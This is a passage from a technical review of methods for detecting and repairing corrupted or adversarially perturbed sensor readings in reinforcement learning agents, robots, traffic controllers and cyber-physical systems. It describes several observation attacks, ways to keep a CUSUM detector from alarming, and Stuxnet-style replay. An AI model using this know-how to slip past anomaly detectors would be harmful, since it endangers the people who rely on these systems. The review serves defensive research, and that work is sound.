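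The learned master, which has to detect the attack itself, trained on the pendulum task with the usual schedule of 5,000 attacked and 10,000 clean steps. It started with two untrained sub-policies. After some initial learning, it almost always used one during attacks and the other at clean times. This shows that an agent can use reward to detect a long, strong attack without labels. Havens and colleagues don't compare the learned master's return with the baseline's, so it remains unclear how much of the oracle's lead over the baseline it would keep.

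### Late alarms and ambiguous ones

The advantage usually reveals an attack only after the agent has acted on false information. Havens and colleagues accept this delay as a limitation. The delay is longest in tasks where rewards are rare, such as Pong, where the reward comes only when someone wins a point.

Chance variation in rewards delays detection further. Suppose an attack lowers the average advantage by 0.1 per step, while single estimates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The average over n independent steps has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so it takes 900 steps for the drop to reach three standard deviations. The detector could therefore catch a 5,000-step attack while it was under way, but not a 10-step one.

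To see how the two signals differ, suppose an agent can steer left or right, its current position has a value of 10, and γ is 1. On an ordinary step, it receives a reward of 1 and reaches a position with a value of 9, so the advantage is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The policy chooses left with probability 0.90 given the predicted frame and 0.85 given the received one, so the gap in action probabilities, summed over both actions, is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

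Now an attacker perturbs a single frame, leaving its estimated value at 10 but cutting the probability of "left" to 20%. The gap is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and visual foresight flags the frame before the agent acts. If it didn't, the agent would steer right, receive no reward and reach a position valued at 6. The advantage would then be 0 + 6 − 10 = −4, but it could be calculated only after the agent had made the mistake.

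| Situation | Gap in action probabilities | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 | 0 |
| One perturbed frame | 1.4, before the action | −4, after the action |
| Consistent false picture | 0.1 | −1 per step |
| Gust of wind, true observations | 1.4, on the next frame | −4, on the next frame |

In the third row, the attacker shows a false but believable sequence of frames. The predictor follows the false sequence, so the gap stays small. The agent expects to earn 1 per step and gets 0, while the next false position still looks worth 9, so the advantage is 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. Havens and colleagues make this argument for their method and add that an attacker could avoid detection only by showing states in which the agent already expects a poor reward. They consider such an attack very hard or impossible to compute, but they didn't test it, and an attacker who can make the situation look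 hopeless might avoid detection.

The last row involves no interference. A gust pushes the agent to a position worth 6, and both signals look the same as in an attack. Visual foresight's fallback is harmful here because it replaces the correct received frame with a wrong prediction, so the agent would steer as if the gust had never happened.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested real changes of this kind. They had DreamerV3 predict 16 steps ahead, then compared its predictions with what happened. The prediction error rose when they increased gravity by half for a simulated walking figure, when they tripled the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow, and when they hit a flying drone with a broomstick. In each case the sensors reported correctly and the world had changed. Domberg and Schildbach therefore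 caution that the error can show only that something is abnormal, not what it is. One response they suggest is an emergency stop, which doesn't require the agent to decide whether the sensor or the prediction is wrong.

The size of the error wasn't a reliable guide either. In the robot arm test, the average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 after the gear fault, but it had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. A threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have flagged normal work. The errors in individual readings were more informative, and the largest was in the speed of the faulty elbow.

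The error in the predicted reward was less consistent. It rose clearly after the gravity and gear changes but fell slightly when the broomstick hit the real drone. This drone earned most of its reward for reaching waypoints, so the effect of a blow depended on how close the drone was to one.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) derives a threshold from how far the received observation departs from the distribution that the world model predicted, instead of requiring one chosen by hand. This makes such a detector easier to set up, but a departure can still come from either the sensor or the world.

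### Surprise compared with a trained classifier

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared a signal learned from clean data with a classifier trained on labels. The signal was the world model's surprise, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution over the latent state predicted before an observation arrives and the distribution that includes the observation. The classifier learned from 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise. With either detector, the agent ignored rejected images and drove using its own predictions instead. The table gives average scores in the four-lane task with 75% of the images corrupted.

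| Corruption | Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 571.9 | 241.7 |
| Parts of the image covered | 483.5 | 275.6 |
| Colour fringes | −188.4 | 105.5 |
| Shifts in contrast or brightness | −466.1 | 71.7 |
| Glare | −578.1 | 100.4 |

The classifier earns more than twice as much on the noise it was trained for, and it also does well on covered images. It does far worse on the other three kinds, presumably because it accepts many of the corrupted images. Surprise stays far below the classifier's best score, but its average is positive in every row. The scores vary widely, with standard deviations from 131 to 634, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. CIQ similarly lost return on types of interference that it hadn't trained with.

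When an agent has several sensors, it can use surprise to choose among them instead of relying on a prediction alone. Zollicoffer and colleagues gave a simulated car seven inputs, including a camera, a laser scanner and several kinds of overhead map. The agent first measures the surprise from each input alone. It then removes inputs one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and acts on the combination that gives the least surprise. This takes about 14 checks instead of the 128 needed to test every combination. Missing inputs also cause surprise, so they hid random inputs during training to teach the world model to handle gaps.

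When up to five inputs failed, this agent generally scored higher than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on Gaussian noise, and one trained to tolerate missing inputs. All four did worse when the failed inputs delivered old frames, which fits Mittag and colleagues' finding that late readings are hard to detect. At least one input always worked, so the agent always had some information.

Choosing the least surprising inputs also carries a risk on a real road. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the camera that shows the pedestrian may be the most surprising input and therefore the first the agent removes. Zollicoffer and colleagues' driving tests measured how failed inputs affected the score, but not how often the agent discarded a correct input.

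## Detecting and repairing corrupted readings in simulated robots

Visual foresight replaces a suspect frame with a predicted one. But a slightly perturbed observation still contains most of the information the agent needs, so the agent could try to repair it instead. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) does this with simulated robots. One network detects corrupted observations and another repairs them. The robot's original policy then acts on the repaired observations without retraining.

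### A detector that rebuilds its input

Both networks are variational autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a latent state z, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the input from z. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z, and the network draws the number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. Xiong and colleagues also gave both networks gated recurrent units, layers that carry a memory h from one step to the next, so the detector evaluates each observation using information from earlier ones.

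For an observation o, training maximises

L = E[log p(o | z, h)] − KL(q(z | o, h) ‖ prior(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds o accurately. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for z and a reference distribution called the prior, and it discourages the encoder from storing arbitrary detail in z. The prior is usually a normal distribution centred on zero, but here its centre depends on the input. Xiong and colleagues took this change from a detector for a robot that helps feed people.

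The detector trains only on observations from a working policy that nobody is attacking, so it learns to rebuild normal movement. If an attacker shifts a joint angle, the network tends to rebuild something closer to normal, and the difference gives the attack away. With o′ as the rebuilt observation, the detector flags o when the largest error in any single reading passes a threshold C:

max over i of |oᵢ − o′ᵢ| > C

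Suppose a robot has 17 readings, and the network rebuilds 16 of them with an error of 0.01 and the altered one with an error of 0.20. The average error is only 0.02, which is hard to tell from normal, but a threshold of 0.1 on the largest error catches the alteration. However, a single unaltered reading that the network rebuilds badly is then enough to cause a false alarm.

### Learning to repair from recorded data

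The repair network, or denoiser, learns to recover original observations from altered ones, using pairs of the two as training data. Attacking a real robot to collect these pairs would make it fall over, so Xiong and colleagues recorded observations while the policy ran under normal conditions and then ran attacks on the recordings. The training data also includes the unaltered recordings, which teach the denoiser to leave clean observations roughly unchanged.

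They tested the defence against four attacks. Each keeps the altered observation within a distance ε of the true one.

- The opposite attack looks for the observation that moves the policy's action as far as possible from its original choice.
- The Q-function attack looks for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the robot's true state.
- The optimal attack comes from a second learning agent, which trains to lower the robot's return.
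- The enchanting attack uses a planner to find a sequence of actions that ends badly, then alters the observation so that the policy takes the first of them. It plans again at every step.

The opposite and Q-function attacks need only the policy and its Q-function, so they work on stored data. The optimal attack has to be trained on a moving robot, and the enchanting attack's planner typically needs data from one too. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser only on the opposite and Q-function attacks and kept the other two for testing.

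The denoiser's training can also include a term that penalises any difference between the policy's actions on denoised clean observations and on denoised attacked ones. This trains the network to preserve the policy's actions as well as restore the readings. A repaired joint angle can be somewhat wrong and still lead to the right action.

### Returns on five robots

The tests used five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a roughly human body. Their observations range from 11 numbers for Hopper to 376 for Humanoid. Each robot had one policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and one trained with TD3, an algorithm that learns a Q-function and a policy that always takes the same action on the same observation.

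The defence raised the return in all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack. Under the opposite attack, Hopper-TD3 went from 390 to 2,219 and HalfCheetah-TD3 from 1,770 to 8,946. Without an attack, those policies' returns are 3,607 and 9,790, so the defended returns are 62% and 91% of normal. The smallest gain was for Walker2d-PPO under the enchanting attack, from 1,582 to 1,741.

The defended Walker2d-PPO scored 4,737 under the Q-function attack, which looks too good because the same policy scores only 4,007 with no attack and no defence. Either the repaired readings happen to suit this policy, or its returns vary a lot from run to run. The published tables don't report how much returns vary, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

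The defence held up against the attacks missing from the denoiser's training. Averaged over the ten policies, the defended return was about 4,100 under the opposite and Q-function attacks and 4,140 under the optimal and enchanting ones. The defence transferred better than CIQ did between types of interference, but its test was easier because all four attacks make small, computed changes within the same limit ε and differ mainly in how they choose the direction. Xiong and colleagues did not test frozen or dead sensors, which would differ more from the training data.

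The defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their return when there was no attack. The detector was 99% accurate on clean data for eight of the ten policies and 95% accurate for the other two, so its false alarm rate was at most about 5%.

### What detection contributes and what repair contributes

Across tests, the detector missed 0% to 8% of altered observations, usually no more than 2%. These misses are too rare to explain why some defended robots did so much better than others. Ant-PPO is the clearest example.

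| Attack on Ant-PPO | Miss rate | Average repair error | Return, no defence | Return, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0% | 0.023 | −351 | 5,404 |
| Q-function | 0% | 0.024 | −157 | 1,042 |
| Optimal | 0% | 0.027 | 558 | 4,574 |
| Enchanting | 0% | 0.026 | 196 | 5,497 |

The robot's return under the Q-function attack is less than a fifth of its return under the enchanting attack, even though the detector caught every altered observation in both cases and the repair was slightly more accurate under the Q-function attack. The repair error is averaged over 111 readings, and a few of them may matter far more than the rest for keeping the robot upright. A denoiser could restore most readings well and still fail on those few.

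The repairs also didn't have to be very accurate. If ε limits the change to each reading separately, the average error left after repair was between 15% and 51% of the largest change the attacker could make. The attacker chose the direction of its change to mislead the policy, but the leftover error probably points in no particular direction. Errors like that partly cancel, as in the linear example at the start of the report.

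Hopper-TD3 is the one case where detection errors might have mattered. Under the opposite attack, the detector caught every altered observation, but its F1 score was only 0.82. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall was 100%, about three in ten of its flags were false. The next lowest F1 score was 0.88, under the optimal attack. Hopper-TD3 earned its lowest defended returns under these two attacks, 2,219 and 2,814 respectively, compared with about 3,300 under the others. The false alarms may have lowered its returns by sending good observations for repair. Or the robot may already have been stumbling, and its unusual but true readings set off the detector.

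The same confusion could make the detector seem more accurate than it is elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues let the attacker act only when the robot's estimated future reward was low, such as when it was about to fall. A detector that only responded to awkward postures would then flag many altered observations for the wrong reason. Researchers could test for this by pushing the robot without altering its sensor readings.

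No test ran the denoiser on every observation, so it is unclear whether the robots need the detector. The evidence from clean runs is mixed. Walker2d-PPO lost 1% of its return with a 5% false alarm rate, so repairing clean observations seems to do it little harm. HalfCheetah-TD3 lost 9% with the same false alarm rate. If false alarms caused that loss, constant repair could substantially reduce this robot's return, and a detector would be useful.

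*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) provides a design for such a test, using a robot policy that acts on camera images. In each of 300 fixed cases, noise and covered patches start partway through a task. Each case runs with no restoration, with constant restoration, and with restoration only when an image-quality check triggers it. The policy and the initial physical state are the same for all three, so any consistent difference in success comes from the restoration and the check.

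Accurate detection matters more when the repair is cruder. The method in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) replaces the output of a single faulty sensor on a walking robot with a healthy value from the same phase of its stride. The replacement doesn't depend on the sensor's current reading, so replacing the wrong sensor's output would discard good data. To find the faulty sensor, the method fits a simpler, transparent model to the policy and measures how much each of 34 groups of readings contributes to the robot's abnormal corrections. In one example, where a rear thigh sensor had a constant error of 0.3, the robot succeeded in 3 of 16 walks before the repair and all 16 after it. One weakness is that the method works out the phase from foot-contact sensors, which can also fail.

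### Comparison with adversarial training

Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which has no detector. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes how ATLA trains an attacker against a fixed agent, then trains the agent against the fixed attacker, and repeats this many times. The agent has to experience attacks during training, which does no damage in a simulator but could break a real robot.

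The table gives the average return over the four attacks, followed by the return under the worst of them.

| Robot | ATLA | TD3 with repair | PPO with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,192 / 1,761 | 2,912 / 2,219 | 3,001 / 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 1,988 / 1,430 | 4,411 / 4,005 | 2,414 / 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,104 / 4,617 | 8,607 / 8,174 | 4,644 / 3,765 |
| Ant | 4,310 / 3,765 | 3,298 / 2,137 | 4,129 / 1,042 |
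| Humanoid | 3,311 / 2,719 | 4,786 / 4,042 | 2,999 / 1,695 |

Repair has a higher average than ATLA in 6 of 10 comparisons and a higher worst case in 5. With TD3 policies, it beats ATLA on both measures for every robot except Ant. With PPO policies, it has the higher average in only two comparisons and the higher worst case in one.

The PPO column is the fairer comparison, because ATLA also trains its agents with methods like PPO. These are on-policy methods, which learn only from data that the current policy collects. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, alternating training had been limited to such methods and took twice as many training steps. TD3 is an off-policy method, and its policies started out stronger, with HalfCheetah-TD3 earning 9,790 under no attack against 8,069 for the PPO version. So part of the TD3 policies' lead over ATLA comes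 from the policies themselves.

ATLA was also no longer the strongest adversarial training method. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) had trained agents against a more effective learned attacker, and they were generally more robust than agents trained with ATLA.

The case for repair is stronger when attacks are rare. On clean input, the defended policies scored higher than ATLA's in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Hopper-PPO, where they trailed by only 19 points out of about 3,200. On clean HalfCheetah, ATLA scored 6,294 and the defended policies scored 8,935 and 7,634. The designer can also add repair to an existing policy and later remove it.

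### An attacker who knows about both networks

In the comparison with ATLA, the attackers had no access to the detector or the denoiser. Xiong and colleagues then gave them access to both. The informed attacker attacks the denoiser and the policy as one network, π(den(o)). It also tries to keep the detector's largest reconstruction error small so that the detector doesn't flag the observation.

The return rose in 23 of the 40 tests, fell in 16 and stayed the same in one. The biggest drop was 28%, for Ant-TD3 under the opposite attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together, and to the random draws inside both autoencoders.

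The rises in return are a sign that the search for informed attacks was weak. An attacker who learns more about the defence can still use the old attack, so the strongest informed attack must do at least as much damage as the uninformed one. Yet Hopper-TD3's return under the opposite attack rose by 63% when the attacker was informed, from 2,219 to about 3,617, slightly more than the policy earns with no attack.

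The 16 falls don't establish the maximum damage either, since they come from the same kind of search. The detector's score depends only on the reading with the largest error, which makes the search harder. Lowering that error may make another reading the worst, and the search can go back and forth between them. The random draws also add noise to the gradient. An attacker could get around both problems by penalising every reading whose error is over the threshold and averaging the gradient over many draws. Carlini and Wagner also had to improve their first informed attack before it beat an image detector with random elements.

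A more cautious reading uses the lower return in each test, whether the attack was informed or uninformed. Hopper-TD3 then stays at 2,219 under the opposite attack, and Ant-TD3 falls from 3,516 to about 2,530. Repair still beats ATLA on 6 averages and 5 worst cases. So the attacks that Xiong and colleagues tried don't overturn their result, but a better attack might. For the informed attacks, they report only returns, so it's unclear whether the attacker got past the detector or mainly spoiled the repair.

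### Repair without a detector in traffic control

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repairs corrupted sensor readings in traffic signal control. A controller at each junction reads how many vehicles are waiting or moving in each lane and chooses which directions get a green light. MDRC sits between the sensors and the controller and, like the denoiser, leaves the controller unchanged. It assumes that a separate detector has already flagged the corrupted readings.

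The repair uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data in small steps. When readings are noisy, the model starts from those readings and cleans them up, using earlier readings and the previous signal as a guide. When sensors are missing, it keeps the known readings and fills in the others, but only if it receives information about which sensors have failed.

MDRC also has to work in cities it hasn't seen. During training, the system copies the shared weights θ, trains the copy on one city's data to get new weights φ, and moves θ a short way towards them:

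θ ← θ + μ(φ − θ)

With μ at 0.1, θ moves a tenth of the way. Repeating this across several cities gives starting weights that adapt quickly to a new city.

In simulations based on real traffic data, MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.77% under noise and computed attacks, compared with RobustLight, an earlier repair system from some of the same researchers. With one or two of a junction's four directional sensors missing, it reduced travel time by 12.75%. The largest reduction was 52%, in one Hangzhou dataset with two sensors missing, where the average trip fell from 825 to 395 seconds.

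Repair sometimes made results worse even when the readings really were corrupted. In 8 of 100 combinations of dataset, controller, attack and attack strength in Jinan and Hangzhou, trips took longer with MDRC than with no repair. Most of these differences were small, and the largest was 5.7%. A perfect detector wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have triggered the same repairs.

Losses were much larger when the repair model had been trained on a different city. In one Hangzhou dataset with random noise, a model trained on Jinan lengthened the average trip from 513 to 684 seconds. Adapting the model with just 100 samples from Hangzhou cut the average to 354 seconds. A repair model fills gaps with what was normal in its training data, so it can do harm where normal traffic is different.

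In the main tests, Li and colleagues sent the corrupted readings straight to the repair model, without a detector. This isolates the quality of the repair, but it is equivalent to using a detector that misses nothing when every reading is corrupted. In an additional simulation, half of the sensor channels failed, and the detector found either 60% or 80% of the failed ones. In Jinan, the average trip took 704 seconds without repair, 485 seconds when the detector found 60%, and 386 seconds when it found 80%. Repair is therefore useful even with a mediocre detector, at least for dead sensors. However, each figure comes from only three runs, and the unrepaired times had a standard deviation of 200 seconds.

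That simulation had no false alarms, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of repairing good readings. They also ran the system for just over nine hours with real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller. It returned a decision in 99.79% of cycles, and they estimate that each decision takes about 38 milliseconds, well within the one-second limit. They didn't measure whether repair improved traffic there.

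To decide how sure the detector should be before it triggers a repair, an operator needs to know how much a false alarm lengthens trips. In one Jinan dataset with moderate noise, repair saved about 35 seconds per trip. If repairing clean readings added 5 seconds, then under the earlier rule for fallbacks, the detector should trigger a repair whenever the probability of corruption was above 5/40, or 12.5%. If it added 35 seconds, the threshold would be 50%.

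## A controller that estimates which sensor is under attack and tests it

MDRC needs a separate detector to find the faulty traffic sensors. Control engineers build such detectors from equations that describe how a machine moves. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) adds a way to estimate which sensor is under attack. Its system, LASE-AD (learning-augmented state estimation for attack detection), keeps a probability of attack for each sensor and switches off those that are likely under attack. When it is unclear whether a sensor is under attack, LASE-AD can also move the machine in a way that makes this clearer.

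### Testing the gap between prediction and measurement

The control engineer's usual starting point is a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement from its estimate of the machine's state and the latest control input, then uses the measurement that arrives to correct the estimate. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual, z. In normal operation, residuals vary randomly around zero with a known variance σ². A chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals from the last few steps:

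g = Σ z² / σ²

Over ten steps, g averages 10 in normal operation, and a threshold of 18.3 gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running score S and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ:

S ← max(0, S + |z| − b)

The designer chooses b so that S stays low in normal operation. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) combined this test with an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear equations. On a drone, this detector caught nearly every attack with a false alarm rate below 2%. An earlier detector with linear equations and a fixed window had a false alarm rate of about 40% when it caught nearly all attacks. In simulation, wind gusts set off false alarms in the new detector because its equations left out the wind. Adding a wind sensor helped prevent them.

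An attacker who knows the CUSUM settings can push S up to τ and hold it there without raising an alarm. With τ = 1 and b = 0.1, that allows an error of 1.1 in the first step and 0.1 in every later one. Quinonez and colleagues simulated attacks of this kind on a drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds. The drone crashed with the earlier detector, but with theirs it drifted slowly and returned to its intended height afterwards, even though the detector never raised an alarm.

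### Replayed measurements and watermarks

Some attackers can send readings that pass a residual test. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm hid its sabotage of uranium centrifuges in Iran in 2010. Before each attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it ran the centrifuges at destructive speeds.

A replay attack replaces current sensor readings with recorded ones, and it works because the recorded readings are real. When the replay starts, the filter's estimate may not match the recording, but in many systems each correction brings it closer. If the gap halves at every step, it shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size in ten steps. Once the gap is small, the residuals look normal. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves that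 a chi-squared detector eventually flags such a replay no more often than clean data.

A watermark makes old readings recognisable. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to each control input. It can predict the latest signal's effect on genuine measurements and subtract it, but replayed measurements contain the effect of an old signal, which this subtraction doesn't remove.

Suppose each input to a simple system affects only the next measurement, and ordinary disturbances give the residual a variance of 1. If the watermark's effect has a variance of 0.25, a replay raises the residual's variance to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, because the replayed measurement contains the old watermark and the controller subtracts the new one. The ten-step chi-squared test then flags 27% of replayed windows instead of 5%. If the watermark's effect has a variance of 1, the same as the disturbances, the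 residual's variance rises to 3 and the test flags 81%.

A larger watermark also disturbs the machine more. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation of four connected water tanks. They considered watermarks that raised the control cost, a combined measure of control error and effort, by 10% to 100%. Watermarks also fail against some attackers who know the system well enough to imitate its statistics.

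For linear systems, Satchidanandan and Kumar prove a stronger result under certain conditions. Even if every sensor is malicious and they all cooperate, they can stay undetected only if the distortion they add has zero average power, meaning that the squared distortion averages to zero over unlimited time. A short attack contributes nothing to that average, so the result doesn't rule out a brief attack that does serious damage.

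Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests*, developed watermark tests that work with limited data and used them to decide when to switch sensors. Their controller normally uses accurate sensors that an attacker can reach, such as satellite positioning. When a test signals an attack, it switches to less accurate sensors that the attacker cannot reach, such as an infrared sensor on the vehicle. It must keep using them for a minimum number of steps, because rapid switching can make the system unstable even if it is stable with either set of sensors alone. This fallback works only if the designer knows in advance which sensors are safe.

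### A probability of attack for each sensor

LASE-AD cannot assume that any particular sensor is safe. *Kalman Filter Based Secure State Estimation and Individual Attacked Sensor Detection*, by Basiri, Thistle and colleagues, had already extended the chi-squared test to identify individual attacked sensors. Identifying them is harder when software combines the readings of several sensors into one before the filter uses it, as in many drones and cars.

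Andersson and Dán therefore draw a graph that links each sensor to the parts of the state that it helps to measure. Their test is a version of Cartpole, the pole-balancing task from the CIQ experiments, with three sensors:

- a wheel encoder, which measures the cart's position and speed
- an outside camera, which measures the cart's position and the pole's angle
- an inertial unit, which measures the cart's acceleration and how fast the pole is turning.

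The position reading combines the encoder and the camera, and the speed reading combines the encoder and the inertial unit. LASE-AD treats a reading as false if any sensor that feeds it is under attack.

An anomaly detector (the CUSUM test from *SAVIOR*, in the experiments) checks each reading separately and raises an alert if it detects an anomaly. LASE-AD then uses Bayes' rule, with the detector's false alarm rate and miss rate, to update the probability that each sensor is under attack. Alerts from a CUSUM test tend to come in runs, so each rate has two values, one for steps that follow an alert and one for steps that don't.

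The designer can measure the false alarm rates on clean data, but seldom has enough examples of real attacks to measure the miss rates. LASE-AD represents uncertainty about the miss rates with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown proportion. Only the distribution's average matters in a single update, so a designer who is almost certain that the miss rate is 30% gets the same update as one who considers 30% a rough guess. The distribution's width would matter if LASE-AD learned the miss rates as it ran, which Andersson and Dán leave for future work. They used a miss rate of 30% in the experiments.

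Suppose a single sensor feeds a reading and has a 10% probability of being under attack. The detector didn't raise an alert at the last step, and its false alarm rate is 5% and its miss rate 30%. If it now raises an alert, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 61%

This calculation uses the two rates as the paper defines them. The paper's formula for the likelihood of an alert swaps them, applying the false alarm rate to readings under attack and the miss rate to clean ones. With that formula, the alert would lower the probability from 10% to 0.8%. The swap is probably a mistake in the write-up, since LASE-AD identified the attacked sensors in the experiments.

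The graph becomes useful when sensors share readings. The table uses the same rates and considers only the position and speed alerts.

| Alerts | Encoder | Camera | Inertial unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Position and speed | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Position only | 19% | 51% | 5% |
| Neither | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Alerts on both position and speed point to the encoder, because one attack on it would explain both. An alert on position alone points to the camera, because an attack on the encoder would probably have affected the speed reading too.

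At the next step, LASE-AD starts from these new probabilities and treats the sensors as independent, which loses some information. After alerts on both readings, the camera has a 20% probability of being under attack, mainly because an attack on the encoder explains the alerts better. If the encoder turned out to be clean, the same alerts would imply a 61% probability for the camera. LASE-AD stores only the 20%, so it would need further alerts to reach the right conclusion.

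LASE-AD stops using a sensor when the estimated probability that the sensor is under attack gets too high, whereas the denoiser for simulated robots repairs bad readings. LASE-AD also recalculates the state from stored recent measurements without that sensor, to remove errors that the false readings have already caused. The remaining sensors must still be able to supply every part of the state.

### Choosing an input that separates two explanations

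If alerts leave the probability that a sensor is under attack near 50%, LASE-AD can probe the sensor by choosing a control input for the information it will provide. It first estimates the state twice, once with all the sensors and once without the suspected one. If that sensor has been sending false readings, the two estimates differ, and so may the predicted effects of a given control input.

The gap between the two predicted measurements has the form

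gap = F + G · u

where u is the control input. F is the part of the gap that would exist without any push, and G is the difference between the two estimates in how strongly a push acts. LASE-AD chooses the u that makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions as large as possible. When both predictions have a similar variance σ², this divergence is approximately gap² / 2σ².

Suppose, in simplified units, that one estimate has the pole upright and the other has it leaning by 30 degrees, and that a push of size u changes the turning speed by u times the cosine of the angle. Each unit of push then changes the speed by 1 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, so G is about 0.13. If F is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the divergence is 0.02 with no push, 4.1 with a push of 10 and 3.1 with a push of −10, so LASE-AD would choose the push of 10.

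Nonlinear dynamics are necessary because G must be nonzero. In a linear system, a push has the same effect whatever the state is, so both predictions move by the same amount and no choice of u can widen the gap between them. Watermarks work in linear systems because they check whether a measurement contains a secret signal instead of comparing two estimates of the state. However, checking only for the watermark would miss a constant error added to a genuine reading, because the signal would still be there.

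With a single control input, the best probe is always at one end of the allowed range, since the divergence grows with the square of the gap. Probing could therefore knock the pole over. LASE-AD allows only inputs that keep the predicted state safe under both estimates, because either could be wrong. This check covers only the next step, which lasts 5 milliseconds in the experiments. Several pushes could each pass the check and still leave the pole in a position that is hard to recover from.

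After a probe, LASE-AD compares the new measurement with both predictions and again updates the probability that the suspected sensor is under attack. If that probability starts at 55% and the measurement is five times as likely under an attack as without one, it rises to 86%. If the sensor is clean, the two estimates should be close and the probability should hardly change.

### Why probe only in a middle band

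LASE-AD probes a sensor when its probability of attack lies between a lower and an upper threshold. To justify this rule, Andersson and Dán analyse a simpler problem in which an agent must declare at each step whether a sensor is under attack. Before each declaration, the agent can use either a basic test, which represents ordinary control, or a more accurate test with a larger penalty, which represents probing.

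For example, suppose the less accurate test has false alarm and miss rates of 30%, and the more accurate test has rates of 10%. The table gives the chance that the agent's declaration is wrong.

| Probability of attack | Error after cheap test | Error after accurate test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
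| 95% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

When the probability of an attack is 5%, the accurate test can't change the decision. Even a positive result raises the probability only to 32%, so the agent would still declare the sensor clean. If the penalty for using the accurate test is equivalent to a 10-point increase in the error rate, the test is worth using only when the probability of an attack is between 20% and 80%.

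Andersson and Dán prove that the accurate test is worth its immediate cost either nowhere or within a single band like this one. In the proof, they wrongly describe the reduction in error as a concave function of the probability. The function is flat at both ends, but it rises and then falls in between, so the result still holds. They also show that an agent that plans ahead should use the accurate test everywhere in the band, and possibly outside it, because better information now also helps with later decisions.

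The simpler problem assigns a fixed penalty to the accurate test. In the real task, a push does little harm when the pole is upright but may do a lot when the pole is about to fall. A rule that also used the pole's position might therefore do better than fixed thresholds.

### The Cartpole experiments

Each simulation lasted ten seconds and counted as a failure if the pole leaned more than 90 degrees. The attacker added constant errors to the readings. For the encoder, the error was 0.5 in both position and speed.

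| Attack | Encoder | Inertial unit | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | For 0.5 seconds or longer | None | None |
| Two sensors | From 3 to 6 seconds | From 4 to 7 seconds | None |
| Three sensors | From 3 to 4 seconds | From 4 to 6 seconds | From 6 to 7 seconds |

In the last case, the attacker targeted every sensor but only one at a time, so LASE-AD always had two sensors that were not under attack. When the attacks on the encoder and inertial unit overlapped, only the camera was unaffected.

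Andersson and Dán compared LASE-AD with five alternatives. One had no defence. Three were Kalman filters that gave less weight to surprising measurements, and Andersson and Dán tuned these separately for each attack. The last ignored all the sensors after an alert and relied on the filter's predictions until an oracle signalled that the attack was over.

Some of the alternatives survived the half-second attack on the encoder, but all five failed in all 50 runs under every longer attack. LASE-AD failed much less often. During an attack, the alternatives relied mainly on predictions, which drifted, as Lin and colleagues' predicted frames would during a long black-out. Even the oracle didn't help, because the pole had fallen before the attack ended. LASE-AD could keep correcting its estimate with the sensors that weren't under attack.

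Without an attack, the pole never fell under any method, and LASE-AD's control error was no higher than the alternatives'. Its false alarms therefore did little harm in this task. Its error rose when several sensors were attacked, partly because it had fewer sensors left and their readings were noisier. These error figures cover only runs in which the pole stayed up, so they exclude the worst outcomes.

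### What probing adds

Andersson and Dán tested two versions of LASE-AD. They tuned the first against a simulated attacker who switched attacks on and off at random, which produced a narrow probing band, from 50% to 59%. They tuned the second on clean data, where probing brings no benefit, and it never probed.

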